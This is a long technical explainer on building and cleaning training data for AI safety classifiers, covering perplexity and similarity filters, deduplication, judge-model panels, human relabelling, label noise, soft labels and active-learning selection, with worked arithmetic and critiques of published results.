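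Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, can catch both kinds of nonsense. It is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for preserving a chatbot's safety training during later fine-tuning, drops synthetic queries with very high perplexity as probable noise and those with very low perplexity as probably trivial. The stray quotation marks would presumably be dropped for high perplexity and the repeated comment for low perplexity. But "need a txt that gets her 2 send the bank code" is also less predictable than a tidy sentence, so a strict upper limit would remove the realistic spelling that style mutation was supposed to add.

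Refusals should also be thrown away. If the generator answers a request for a fraud query with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the apology enters the training set with the intended label, "unsafe". The software company ServiceNow used a judge model and keyword checks to remove refusals and harmless replies from the data for its guard model *AprielGuard* (2025). Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a prompted language model to remove refusals from both the generated queries and the generated answers.

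Keyword checks take little compute but are crude. A search for "I can't help", meant to catch refusals, would also delete "I can't help thinking she'd send the code if I sounded like her bank, so write that text", which is a useful fraud query. If the classifier will be used on responses, a polite refusal is worth keeping with the label "safe".

Off-topic text is harder to define. *GR-SAP* drops queries whose meaning is too far from a list of safety keywords. This filter would remove a question about the weather, but it might also remove Apple's seed about songs "for when everything feels pointless and empty", which doesn't mention self-harm.

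The benefit of removing off-topic text is also uncertain. For *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) had GPT-3 write texts for eight classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews by sentiment. One researcher read 360 texts per task and found that 0% to 21% were off-topic or fitted none of the labels. For the four tasks with enough of these texts, the researchers trained a simple model on these judgements to filter the rest. The filter had no consistent effect on the accuracy of the final classifiers. They suspect it removed some useful examples near the boundary between labels.

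### Exact and near duplicates

A query that appears 500 times counts 500 times in the training loss, as does any error in its label. Exact copies are easy to find. To catch near duplicates, ServiceNow compared each new text with those already in the dataset and discarded it if their embedding similarity exceeded 0.7 or their ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.9.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps. You divide the length of that sequence by the length of each text and take the harmonic mean of the two results. Take these two queries:

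- "Write a text that persuades my grandmother to tell callers her bank code"
- "Write a text that forbids my grandmother to tell callers her bank code"

Each query has 13 words, and the two share 12 in the same order, so the score is 12/13, or about 0.92. The filter would delete whichever came second, even though one query is harmful and the other is harmless. Comparing only queries with the same label, as Ant Group did, avoids this.

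ServiceNow removed duplicates before adding typing errors, paraphrasing words and rearranging sentences. In the reverse order, the filter would have deleted many of those variants. Jahan and colleagues, by contrast, kept a reworded sentence only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.90. This threshold and ServiceNow's come from different embedding models, so they aren't directly comparable. But a pipeline that applied both rules with the same model, and kept the originals, would throw away every paraphrase.

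### Queries unlike real ones

After these steps, the remaining queries may be readable and distinct but still sound nothing like real users. Apple's similarity filter is meant to remove them. It turns each synthetic query $s$ into an embedding $f(s)$ and compares it with the embeddings of a set $R$ of real validation examples, which the developers have set aside for checking the classifier. It keeps the query if

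$$\max_{r \in R} \cos\bigl(f(s), f(r)\bigr) \geq 0.60, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The query therefore has to resemble only one real example. Suppose there are two real examples, a fraud request at (1, 0) and a hateful joke at (0, 1), and the generator has written three queries. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The first query, at (0.6, 0.8), has a cosine of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 with the fraud request.

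| Synthetic query | Vector | Cosine with fraud request | Cosine with hateful joke | Maximum | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam message full of slurs | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Romance scam | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Fraud request hidden in a poem | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 | −0.96 | 0.28 | −0.48 |

The filter keeps the first two queries and discards the third. The last column is included because Ilin and colleagues describe the method in two ways. Their formula takes the maximum, as above, but their text compares each synthetic query with the average embedding of the real examples in its class. Under that second version, the filter would also discard the romance scam, which closely resembles a real query but is far from the average. Using the average favours queries that are typical of the whole class, whereas using the maximum can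 keep unusual ones if the validation set contains something similar. The formula also doesn't require the real example to have the same label, so a harmless query that the generator wrongly labelled "unsafe" could pass the filter because it resembles a real harmless one.

Ilin and colleagues applied the filter to the synthetic data they generated from ToxicChat. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 with the million unfiltered queries to 0.77 with the filtered subset, and AUPRC from 0.56 to 0.79. These are by far the largest gains they report for any cleaning step.

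The filter may well help less elsewhere, because the real examples it relies on come from ToxicChat, the same benchmark used to measure the gain. Lin and colleagues split ToxicChat into a training half and a test half, with no separate validation set, and Ilin and colleagues don't say which half their validation examples came from. If they came from the test half, the filter selected training data for its resemblance to the test. Even if they came from the training half, which would make the comparison fairer, the result shows only that the filter can fit a classifier to one chatbot's users when the developer already has examples from them.

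The filtered set was also smaller. Ilin and colleagues' classifier trained on 100,000 unfiltered queries scored 0.59 on F1 and 0.67 on AUPRC, better than the one trained on a million. Using less data could therefore account for over 40% of the AUPRC gain, though only about a sixth of the F1 gain. Training on a random subset the same size as the filtered set would have shown how much of the gain came from using less data, but they don't report doing this.

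Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the real training half of ToxicChat, about 5,000 queries, and got an F1 of 0.72 on the human-labelled test queries. Apple's 0.77 is five points higher, but the comparison is rough because the models and the exact test queries differ. It still suggests that much of the filter's gain came from undoing the harm done by the unfiltered data.

The missing comparison with random selection exists for a very similar filter. In *Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Learning from Synthetic Data with Multimodal LLMs*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect false claims in pairs of images and text. Their filter, also called SemSim, like Apple's, ranks synthetic examples by their similarity to the average of some unlabelled real examples from the test set. They fine-tuned a model with 13 billion parameters on 750 selected examples and compared it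 with one trained on randomly chosen examples. The table gives the macro-F1 over three runs.

| Test set | Random selection | Similarity filter |
|---|---|---|
| MediaEval | 0.568 | 0.687 |
| Snopes | 0.540 | 0.521 |
| Snopes with more mismatched images | 0.758 | 0.716 |

The filter helped a lot on MediaEval, where the posts cluster around 17 news events. On the two Snopes sets, which consist of unrelated claims, it did slightly worse than random selection, though the differences are close to the variation between runs. Selecting more examples made the MediaEval score slightly worse. Zeng and colleagues think this is because larger selections drift towards the average of all the events and away from each one. So the filter seems to depend on real data concentrated in a few topics, which a music app might have but a general chatbot probably doesn't.

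### Queries the classifier can't fit

Some examples still have a high loss after a classifier has trained for a while. One common reason is that the label is wrong and the rest of the data pulls the classifier towards the right answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EntropyStop*, explain the same effect in models that look for outliers in unlabelled data. Losses fall quickly on ordinary examples, which are numerous and push the model's weights in similar directions, but stay high on outliers, which are rare and push in scattered directions.

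A loss filter will therefore fail when many wrong labels come from a single mislabelled seed. These labels are neither rare nor scattered, so the classifier can learn them, and their loss falls like that of other examples.

Even when the errors are random, it is hard to know where to cut. Apple's loss-based filter tries to create a visible gap between good and bad examples by changing the training objective. For query $n$ in a batch of $N$, let $\hat{y}_n$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to the query's label. Training minimises

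$$J = L_n - H, \qquad L_n = -\ln \hat{y}_n, \qquad H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n \ln p_n$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is the entropy of the losses in the batch, and training pushes it up because of the minus sign. After training, the developer plots all the losses. Ilin and colleagues expect three bell curves, for safe queries, unsafe queries and anomalies. A program can fit the curves and remove the queries under the one with the highest average loss.

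Apple's researchers never define $p_n$, which makes the method difficult to reproduce. Huang and colleagues use $p_n$ for the query's share of the batch's total loss, and that is the natural reading here. Suppose four queries have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.7, and the last is mislabelled. Their shares are 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 and 0.9, and the entropy is about 0.43. If all four losses were 0.75, the total would be the same but the entropy would be 1.39, the highest possible value. On this reading, Apple's extra term rewards the classifier for making the mislabelled query *less* conspicuous.

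Huang and colleagues' results also support this. They proved that, under certain assumptions, better separation of outliers tends to go with lower entropy, and they found a strong link between the two on many real datasets. Their method therefore stops training when the entropy is lowest. However, their models reconstruct unlabelled data rather than classify text.

Apple's justification is that a bell curve has the highest entropy for a given average and spread. But that applies to the distribution of loss values, not to each query's share of the total, and it would favour one bell curve, not three. Still, Ilin and colleagues' plot for the WildGuardMix training data has a clearly separate third group, which the plot for ordinary cross-entropy lacks, so the filter may work for some reason other than the one they give. A developer should at least read some of the third group before deleting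 it, because fitting three curves always produces one with the highest average, even in clean data.

The table shows the scores of classifiers trained before and after this cleaning.

| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| ToxicChat | 0.492 | 0.589 | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| HarmBench | 0.846 | 0.988 | 1 | 1 |
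| WildGuardMix | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.931 |

F1 rose on every test set, but AUPRC fell slightly on two of them. On ToxicChat, the cleaned classifier was no better at ranking harmful queries above harmless ones. Its scores had apparently just shifted to suit the threshold, so moving the threshold instead might have produced much of the same F1 gain. HarmBench contains no safe prompts, so its AUPRC is always 1 and its F1 depends only on recall. Recall rose from about 73% to 98%, perhaps only because the classifier flagged more of everything. Only WildGuardMix shows clear evidence of better classification.

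These results may not concern newly generated data. The "before" scores are identical to those Ilin and colleagues report for a classifier trained without augmentation, so they apparently cleaned the public datasets, not their million queries. WildGuardMix is mostly synthetic, but others had already curated it.

Apple's team used a simpler rule for a different step, choosing examples to fine-tune a generator. They dropped the 20% of examples with the highest loss, a cutoff they call a heuristic. If 5% of the labels in a set of 800,000 queries were wrong, this rule would remove 160,000 queries, of which at least 120,000 had the right label.

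Other researchers have changed the loss function with the same aim. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) measured how strongly a model preferred each example's given label over the alternatives during training. On this measure, correctly and wrongly labelled examples were 3.20 standard deviations apart with ordinary cross-entropy and 3.43 apart with Blurry Loss, one of the loss functions in the paper. The improvement is modest, but the researchers knew which labels were wrong and could check it directly.

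### When filters remove the borderline cases

Rare but valid queries also differ from the rest of the data and have high losses. One example is Apple's seed about songs for when everything feels pointless, which red-teamers wrote because classifiers miss queries like it. A half-trained classifier might give it only a 5% chance of being unsafe, for a loss of about 3.0. If the generator mistakenly labelled "Play upbeat songs for my morning run" as unsafe, that query might have the same loss. A filter that uses only the loss has to keep both or delete both.

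The similarity filter has the same weakness for a different reason. About 7% of ToxicChat is toxic, so each half has only about 360 toxic queries to represent every kind of harm. Some kinds will have one or two examples and others none. A filter that keeps only synthetic queries similar to a real example will tend to delete the ones that fill those gaps.

How often this happens in safety data is unknown, but an image recognition experiment demonstrates the problem well. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, deliberately mislabelled 10% of a standard set of small pictures and trained on a quarter of the data. Accuracy was 81.8% with a random quarter but 27.5% with the hardest quarter, because so many of the hardest pictures had wrong labels. That supports discarding the examples with the highest losses.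 But they also found that keeping only the examples with the lowest losses leaves the cleanest and least informative data, so a developer can't solve the problem just by discarding more of the high-loss examples.

Their solution is to train several small models briefly, each from a different random start, and rank all the examples by their loss under each model. A mislabelled example is hard for every model, while a borderline one is hard for some and easy for others because small differences in training move the boundary. Suppose a mislabelled query ranks 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 across three models, where 1 is the hardest, and a borderline query ranks 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The variance of the ranks is about 0.0001 for the first query and 0.027 for the second, so the two are easy to tell apart.

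When Horváth and colleagues kept a quarter of the data, a related score based on each example's average rank beat random selection by 3.8 to 11.3 percentage points in every test with deliberately wrong labels. The three extra models added only 2% to 4% to the training compute. On food photos with ambiguous labels, however, the scores did no better than random selection, although they avoided the losses of 4.9 to 8.4 points that other rules caused. Disputed safety queries are probably more like the food photos than the data with deliberately wrong labels. A borderline query such as the pointless-songs seed may be hard for all three models, in which case this method would discard it too.

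A more direct safeguard is for people to read what the filters reject. In *JurEE Not Judges* (2024), Nasrabadi describes doing some of this at an Australian bank. Synthetic queries far from the seeds were investigated or discarded, and people reviewed and relabelled the ones the classifier was unsure about. The aim was for a person to look at almost every synthetic example. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.92 on the bank's own test set, but Nasrabadi didn't test it without the review, so the review's contribution is unknown. The training set also had only about 41,000 examples.

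People can read only a sample of a million queries. If a filter rejects 100,000 of them and reviewers find that 120 of a random 400 rejected queries are valid, then about 30% of the rejected queries, give or take 5 points, are worth keeping. That is enough to show that the filter's threshold is too strict. A rare category might not appear in the sample at all, so it is better to sample each category separately.

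Reviewers can also correct a wrong label instead of discarding the query, which preserves unusual queries that a filter would have deleted. In experiments by Chung and colleagues, replacing the wrong labels in their most varied data raised accuracy by 14.4 percentage points, while removing off-topic text had no consistent benefit. But the corrections came from a simulated reviewer, usually a model trained on real labelled data for the task, data that a team starting a new category wouldn't have.

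A quota for each category protects rare categories without requiring anyone to read the queries. Suppose the generator writes 10,000 bank-code queries and 10,000 romance-scam queries. If 90% of the first group and 5% of the second pass the similarity filter, the training set has 9,000 bank-code queries and 500 romance-scam queries. With a quota, the developer would keep the 4,750 most realistic queries from each group, for the same total. Ant Group set a similar target of about 1,000 examples per risk.

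The evidence for quotas is much weaker than the evidence for correcting labels. Zeng and colleagues balanced true and false claims in their selected data, but their results don't isolate the effect of doing so. Quotas can also put bad queries back into the data. In the example, 4,250 of the romance scams would be queries that the filter had rejected, possibly because they were nonsense. A quota is safer after the earlier filters have removed broken text, refusals and duplicates, and somebody has read a sample of the queries it would restore.

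## Who decides the label, and how reliable is it?

A query can pass every filter and still have the wrong label. Ilin and colleagues advise treating all intended labels as weak. In the Taiwanese project described earlier, people accepted only about a quarter of the queries that a model had written as harmful. A developer who doesn't trust the intended label can get another from a stronger model (a "teacher"), a panel of judge models or human raters.

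| Source of the label | What it takes | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intended label | Nothing extra | Wrong whenever the generator misses its target |
| Teacher model | One answer per query from a large model | The classifier inherits the teacher's policy and blind spots |
| Panel of judge models | Several answers per query | The judges tend to make the same mistakes |
| Human raters | Often three people's time per query | Slow and expensive, and people disagree about borderline cases |

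### When one model checks the labels

Suppose a developer has 100,000 queries that are meant to be unsafe, but 8% of them are no longer harmful, perhaps because of careless paraphrasing. A judge model checks each one and is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless queries.

| | Judged unsafe | Judged safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 82,800 | 9,200 | 92,000 |
| Harmless | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
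| Total | 83,600 | 16,400 | 100,000 |

If the developer discards every example that the judge considers safe, label noise falls from 8% to about 1% (800 out of 83,600). But this removes more correctly labeled examples (9,200) than mislabeled ones (7,200), and the correctly labeled examples it removes are probably the subtle ones.

Replacing the intended labels with the judge's labels would be worse. The training set would then contain 800 harmless queries labelled "unsafe" and 9,200 harmful ones labelled "safe", so label noise would rise from 8% to 10%. Overwriting the existing labels makes sense only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than they contain.

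### Do more judges help?

If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

In the example above, such a panel would cut the noise to about 0.25% and discard only 2,576 good examples. But if all three judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, and the second and third judges add cost without improving accuracy.

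Apple's pipeline uses a panel of this kind. Each model labels the query as safe or unsafe, gives a confidence level and lists any harm categories it finds. After a majority vote, Ilin and colleagues exclude a query if the panel contradicts the query's original label with confidence above a set threshold. They also exclude any query originally labelled unsafe that the panel doesn't label unsafe, at any confidence level. All other queries keep their original labels.

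Under these rules, the pipeline drops the request for songs "for when everything feels pointless and empty" if the judges hesitantly call it safe, but it keeps a query labelled "safe" as a safe example even if they hesitantly call it harmful. The classifier should therefore raise fewer false alarms, but it may also miss more requests as subtle as the one for songs. Ilin and colleagues don't give the number of judges or the threshold, and they report no comparison of results with and without the panel.

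The best evidence on whether judges err independently comes from outside safety. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

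$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel of any size could be equivalent to more than 2.6.

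The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are matters of opinion, but people also disagree about borderline safety queries. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested smaller models on judging whether answers were correct, found a similarly small benefit. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

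Combining different kinds of model may work better than combining similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues built a "probe", a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations instead of the text. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with an ordinary classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and an ordinary classifier stopped substantially more attacks than using either alone, while pairing two ordinary classifiers helped only modestly. They used the pair to screen conversations, but the same reasoning applies to labelling training data.

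### Human raters

Three raters judged each of Google's examples and could overrule the generator's label by majority vote. *ShieldGemma* calls their verdict the "real label", which is reasonable for a query such as the one about bossy chefs, where the generator's label was simply wrong.

People also disagree with each other, and raw agreement can make them look more consistent than they are. If two raters each flag 10% of queries at random, they agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

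$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If these two raters agreed on 90% of queries, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Measured by agreement with human raters, a good judge model can be about as reliable as one more human rater. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judge models with three people on 80 examples. Kappa between judges and people was 0.74 for chatbots' final responses, and the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a judge model labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and all three agreed on 90%. The judge agreed more closely with the less strict person than the two people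 agreed with each other.

These findings are compatible with Kohli's. A judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still share most of its mistakes with other judges. A developer would then gain a lot from the first judge but little from adding a second or third.

Human annotators can't read every query, so developers have to decide which ones to send them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a pipeline that accepts a label only if three models agree on both the verdict and the harm categories. The models agreed on 20,133 examples, and annotators handled the disputed ones. Nobody checks the labels the models agree on, so the pipeline misses any mistake that all three share.

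*DT-Guard* (2026) covers some of those cases. Its developers relabelled public datasets with language models and compared the new labels with the old. When repeated votes unanimously favoured a change, an expert checked it, and the team removed the example if the expert disagreed. This catches shared mistakes only when the models output a wrong label in place of a correct one.

### Relabelling WildGuardMix by hand

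Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel part of WildGuardMix. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the training data and used them to pick difficult prompts from the rest, meaning those with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students wrote what the user wanted in each prompt and rated its harm on a four-point scale, without seeing the original label.

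After the researchers reduced the scale to safe and harmful, the students' labels matched the originals on 72.5% of 1,275 prompts. The students relabelled 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. They relabelled 18.7% of the adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the ordinary prompts. Ferrao and colleagues think the disguises in the adversarial prompts misled the automated labelling more than they misled people.

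The 27.5% figure comes from prompts that the researchers chose because classifiers found them hard. A wrong label can make a prompt look hard, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of WildGuardMix that is mislabelled. The students' labels were also an imperfect standard, with a kappa of only 0.55 on prompts that more than one of them labelled.

The students' labels were still somewhat better for training. With the same prompts and training method, replacing the original labels with the students' changed more than a quarter of them and raised the average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of what the user wanted raised it by the same amount again, to 0.822.

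### Is it an error or a different policy?

A student rated the prompt "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?" completely harmful, but another reader might call it a harmless joke. The students had WildGuard's definitions of harm categories, but a definition of harmful language doesn't settle how mild an insult must be to be acceptable. Until somebody decides that, neither label is a mistake. Hiring more raters would show what most people think of the prompt, but the developer's policy might differ.

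Alibaba's Qwen team observes in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that policies differ more about prompts than about responses. Some developers let borderline prompts through because the chatbot may well answer them safely, while others block them. Under the more permissive approach, the right label can depend on which chatbot receives the prompt. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 509 of 6,000 prompts got a harmful response from at least one of the models tested, and for 159 of those, only one model responded harmfully.

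The Qwen team added a third class, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. The team trained its guard model, Qwen3Guard, on 1.19 million examples, some written or labelled by people and others synthetic. Several Qwen models voted on the initial labels for unlabelled data, and labels produced this way reached an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled examples. Because the models all came from one family, they may well make the same mistakes.

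Few examples were labelled "controversial" at first, so the team found more by exploiting a side effect of training. A classifier becomes more permissive if its training data contains a larger share of safe examples. The team split the data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose classifier on the first half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Both then labelled the second half, and examples on which they disagreed became "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. (The text of the report apparently mixes up which ratio produced the strict classifier.)

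An operator can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows F1 on prompts for the 4-billion-parameter version, before a final cleaning step. Aegis is the predecessor of Aegis 2.0.

| Test set | Two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.711 | 0.662 | 0.809 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.702 | 0.679 | 0.802 |
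| Aegis | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.753 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.877 | 0.885 | 0.845 |

Loose mode gained about 10 points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation but lost almost 11 on Aegis, where strict mode did best. Much of the apparent error on these test sets is therefore a difference in policy, because both modes used the same classifier and training labels.

The gains are weaker evidence that the third class itself helps. Choosing the better mode for each test set requires knowing the scores, but an operator has to choose before deployment. The comparison also lacks a two-class classifier with an adjusted threshold, which might have achieved much of the same effect.

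### Letting a teacher correct the data

The Qwen team's final cleaning step was a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. They split the data in two again, trained models on one part and used them to correct the labels in the other, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Average F1 on prompts rose by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode, and on responses by 0.50 and 0.76 points.

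In strict mode, the gain in the average prompt score came entirely from ToxicChat, which improved by 3.3 points, while the changes on the other six test sets summed to zero. In loose mode, all seven scores rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points, which is better evidence that the cleaning removed real noise.

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) relied much more heavily on a teacher model. Their company, FutureAGI, was building guard models for text, images and audio from public datasets and private company data. When they read samples, many of the original labels seemed to depend on keywords instead of context, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about each example, propose a label and explain it.

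Gemini's labels differed from the existing ones on 20.9% of 48,218 texts. Of these 10,079 changes, 9,738 went from "failed" (unsafe) to "passed" (safe), and 341 went the other way. This pattern could mean that keyword labels had caused thousands of false alarms, or that Gemini applied a more permissive standard than the people who built the datasets. The researchers checked samples of the changes against their own guidelines, but they don't report how many they rejected.

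They were more cautious with images, allowing labels to change only from safe to unsafe. This rule protects recall but leaves any false alarms in the original image labels uncorrected. Apple's panel has the opposite bias and readily removes unsafe examples.

*Protect* reports higher accuracy than WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4.1 in all four of its text categories. However, the 48,218 texts include the test set, so Gemini influenced the labels used for both training and testing. A classifier trained on those labels has an advantage on this test over models that weren't. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison for a similar reason, but they don't report results for a classifier trained on the original labels, so the scores can't show how much the relabelling helped. A test set labelled by people who hadn't seen Gemini's answers would have been much more informative.

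### How much do wrong labels hurt?

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this by flipping training labels at random. The training set had 127,465 conversations with labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Na compared LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that outputs its labels directly, with a 220-million-parameter T5 model that writes its verdict as text. The table shows F1 averaged over the three tasks.

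| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 10% | 0.822 | 0.787 |
| 20% | 0.815 | 0.770 |
| 30% | 0.806 | 0.754 |

For every additional 10% of labels flipped, LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points and T5 about 1.6. Design may not explain this difference, because the two models also differ in size and pretraining, and LeanGuard's noise results seem to come from a single run.

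Na also argues that a guard model which writes out its reasoning before its verdict is no more robust to label errors. With 10% of its training labels flipped, LeanGuard still matched GuardReasoner-1B, a reasoning guard trained on the clean labels (0.822 against 0.821). But Na never trained a reasoning guard on the noisy labels, so we don't know how fast its score would have fallen. When GuardReasoner generated its reasoning again, its verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which is indirect evidence that reasoning is unlikely to correct a mistake learned from bad labels.

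It may seem surprising that a classifier can learn so well when almost a third of its labels are wrong. The explanation is that random errors don't favour any particular kind of query. If $p$ is the probability that a query is unsafe and the developer flips a share $\eta$ of the labels, the classifier learns to predict

$$(1 - \eta)\,p + \eta\,(1 - p)$$

With 30% of labels flipped, an obviously harmful query gets a score of about 0.7 and an obviously harmless one about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. This works only with enough data for the errors to average out, so flipped labels would probably do more harm in a small training set.

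Errors in synthetic data are rarely this random. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 messages warning people about bank fraud, and the pipeline labels all of them "unsafe". Those errors affect only 1% of a training set of 100,000 queries, but every fraud warning is mislabelled, so the classifier will learn to flag them. It would handle fraud warnings better if 30% of all labels were flipped at random instead. Na's results are therefore reassuring about careless slips by raters, but much less so about a mislabelled seed or a type of error that all the judges make. Overall F1 could hide such a problem, because fraud warnings might make up a tiny part of the test set.

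### Labels that express uncertainty

So far, every query has had a "hard" label, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. A soft label is a probability, usually from a larger classifier. If the soft label is $q$ and the classifier being trained predicts $p$, the loss is

$$-\,q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Take the request for a fake bank message to train a company's staff. With the hard label "unsafe", training keeps pushing the classifier's prediction towards 1. If the larger classifier gives the request a probability of 0.6, training pushes the prediction towards 0.6 and leaves the decision to the threshold. Soft labels can also correct mistakes. If a paraphrase has dropped the word "tricks" and the larger classifier gives it 0.1, the intended label "unsafe" no longer counts.

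Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ on soft labels, replacing the hard labels from their synthetic data pipeline with probabilities from a classifier built on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. However, they mention in a footnote that hard labels performed similarly. Perhaps the pipeline's labels were already good enough, or perhaps the larger classifier had learned from similar synthetic data and reproduced the same systematic errors, which soft labels can't remove.

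A bigger labelling problem for this probe was that each label applied to a whole exchange between a user and the chatbot, while the probe, like Anthropic's earlier response classifier, scores every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. If every token in the harmful exchange were labelled "unsafe", the probe would learn to give harmless openings higher harm scores.

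The researchers therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe itself considered most harmful. They averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens at a time to smooth out brief spikes, and then weighted the loss at position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_t$ is the smoothed score. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, their weights would be about 0.7% and 99.3%, so the label would hardly affect the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the penalty on the probe's most confident false alarm. The probe let through the most attacks without smoothing or weighting, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both.

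## What do repeated rounds add, and when do they stop helping?

After one pass of generating, filtering and labelling, a developer has a classifier whose mistakes can guide the next pass. The developer can use those mistakes to choose which queries people label next, generate new queries like the ones the classifier gets wrong, or rewrite the rules that define harm.

The right fix depends on what is missing. If the pool already contains good unlabelled romance-scam queries, better selection is enough. If it contains none, a generator has to write some. If the taxonomy doesn't specify whether a company may request a fake bank message for staff training, more data won't help until someone decides.

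### Choosing what people label next

Google's team had about 134,000 examples for *ShieldGemma* in 2024 and wanted human labels for only 15,000. They chose them with Cluster-Margin, an active-learning algorithm that looks for examples that are both uncertain and different from each other. *ShieldGemma* describes these steps:

1. The language model BERT turns every example into an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm groups examples with similar embeddings.
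3. Another language model, Gemma 1, estimates the probability $p$ that each example violates a policy. The example's margin is $|p - 0.5|$, so a small margin means high uncertainty.
4. The developers keep the examples with the smallest margins, plus 10% of those with large margins in case the model is confidently wrong.
5. They go round the clusters, taking an example from each in turn, until they have enough.

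Suppose there are six queries and the developers can afford to label two.

| Query | p | Margin | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank message as a film prop | 0.52 | 0.02 | Fake bank messages |
| Fake bank message for a school lesson | 0.46 | 0.04 | Fake bank messages |
| Fake bank message for staff training | 0.55 | 0.05 | Fake bank messages |
| Love letter from an invented soldier | 0.60 | 0.10 | Romance |
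| Text asking a grandmother for her bank code | 0.98 | 0.48 | Bank codes |
| Pancake recipe | 0.01 | 0.49 | Cooking |

If they chose by margin alone, they would label the film prop and the school lesson, which raise nearly the same question. If they instead keep the four examples with the smallest margins and then pick from each cluster in turn, they label the film prop and the soldier's letter.

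The 10% of confident cases matter for queries such as Apple's seed about songs for when everything feels pointless. If the model gives that query a probability of 0.03, its margin from 0.5 is 0.47, so no rater would see it without the 10% exception.

Google used 10,500 of the selected examples for training and 4,500 for testing. Because the same algorithm picked both, the test set contains disproportionately many uncertain examples and doesn't resemble ordinary traffic. *ShieldGemma* mentions repeating the steps after labelling only as an option, so its results support choosing one batch well but don't show that further rounds help.

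The Australian banking classifier JurEE, also from 2024, did go through several rounds, with people reviewing the synthetic examples it was unsure about. To make the uncertain examples easier to find, Nasrabadi used label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 with a value such as 0.95 to make the classifier less overconfident.

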